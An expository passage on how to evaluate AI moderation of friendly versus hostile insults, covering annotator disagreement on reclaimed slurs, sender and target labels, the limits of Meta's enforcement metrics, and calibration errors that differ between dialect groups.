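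A platform also can't solve this just by hiring labellers from the group concerned. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed as friendly or proud words. Twenty-one members of these communities each judged 100 posts containing one of the slurs. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators knew the words well, but often couldn't tell from the posts who was speaking or why. Interviews suggested that their own experiences also led them to different readings.

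The two people in the exchange know far more, but their accounts may conflict. Suppose 200 pairs of players each answer in private. Both players say the insults were friendly in 140 pairs and hostile in 30. In the other 30, the sender says they were joking, but the target says they wanted the insults to stop. The history is hostile in 15% of pairs according to the senders and 30% according to the targets. A model that assigns each pair a 0.15 probability of hostility is perfectly calibrated to the senders' labels, but its estimate is half the rate the targets report.

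The tester should score a decision to stop the messages by the target's answer rather than by majority vote. A decision to punish the sender should be scored using both the target's and the sender's answers. The tester should also put the 30 disputed pairs in a separate group to check whether the model detects the conflict and avoids severe penalties.

Even in private, a frightened target may tell a researcher that everything was fine. Harassers have little reason to donate their messages, so a collection that requires both people's consent will probably contain too many happy friendships. When contacting the sender would put the target at risk, researchers could accept the target's account alone and report how many cases they handled this way.

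A platform wouldn't need participants' accounts of every exchange. To audit toxicity labels, Yue sampled comments with known probabilities, collected human judgements on them, and used these to correct the model's labels on the rest. In simulations, the method's estimates of how toxicity changed across a conversation had reliable margins of error once there were about 250 human labels. Yue's human labels came from outside raters, but a platform could use participants' answers in the same way if it accounted for people who refused to reply.

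### What Meta's prevalence figure leaves out

Platforms can avoid the labelling problem in their own statistics by leaving out the difficult cases. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook and Instagram, but counts only content that Meta can recognise as a violation without deeper context.

This is a reasonable way to get a consistent number, since nobody could establish the history behind every sampled insult. But it means the figure would stay the same if Meta's moderators stopped catching persecution that looks like banter. It could fall while such persecution increased, if people who want to hurt someone learned to avoid obvious insults.

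Meta also reports its proactive rate, which is the share of violating content that it acted on before anyone reported it. For conduct that breaks the rules only when the target complains, this rate is zero by design. If Meta became better at handling these complaints, it would act on more reported content and its overall proactive rate would fall. The number of posts it restores provides some evidence of false alarms, but leaves out posts between friends that were wrongly removed and never appealed.

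A platform could supplement these figures with a small, regular survey. The platform would privately ask the targets of randomly chosen insults whether they wanted the messages, then compare their answers with what the moderator did. Some targets would be afraid to answer honestly, so the survey would underestimate the harm, but it would at least include cases that depend on history.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

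A model can look well calibrated overall but be miscalibrated for every group it judges. Suppose two equally large groups of players use different dialects, and the model gives every insult a 20% chance of being harassment. The true rate is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second. The overall rate is 20%, so the overall calibration error is zero. But the model overestimates the danger by 10 points in the first group, where friends have jokes removed or must answer needless questions, and underestimates it by 10 points in the second, where targets of harassment get less protection.

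Safety-Flag couldn't detect this, because it doesn't report errors by dialect or group. The study of reclaimed slurs gives a reason to look for such errors. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the community, and whether they would if the author didn't. For two of the three slurs, scores from Google's Perspective were closer to the answers about outsiders. A moderator with this tendency would treat a friendly use of a slur between two members of a group as though an outsider had written it.

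The study can't show how common such errors are. The researchers recruited a small number of annotators through organisations for people who work on AI, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and don't claim that the results represent whole communities. The low agreement among annotators means that no single level of tolerance for a slur would suit everyone in a group.

A tester could use the paired-history test to look directly for unequal errors. Speakers of each dialect would write their own versions of the exchanges and logs, and the tester would compare the share of complete sets that the model gets right in each dialect. The tester should also count the questions the model asks. If it asks about one group's friendly insults three times as often as another's, it interrupts the first group more, even if every final verdict is correct.

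Testers should check the withheld versions with particular care, because without the log the model can only rely on general expectations, which may include a stereotype about who is aggressive. If the hidden histories are hostile equally often in both groups, the model should assign the same probability to both. A difference would show that it had replaced the missing history with an assumption about the speakers.
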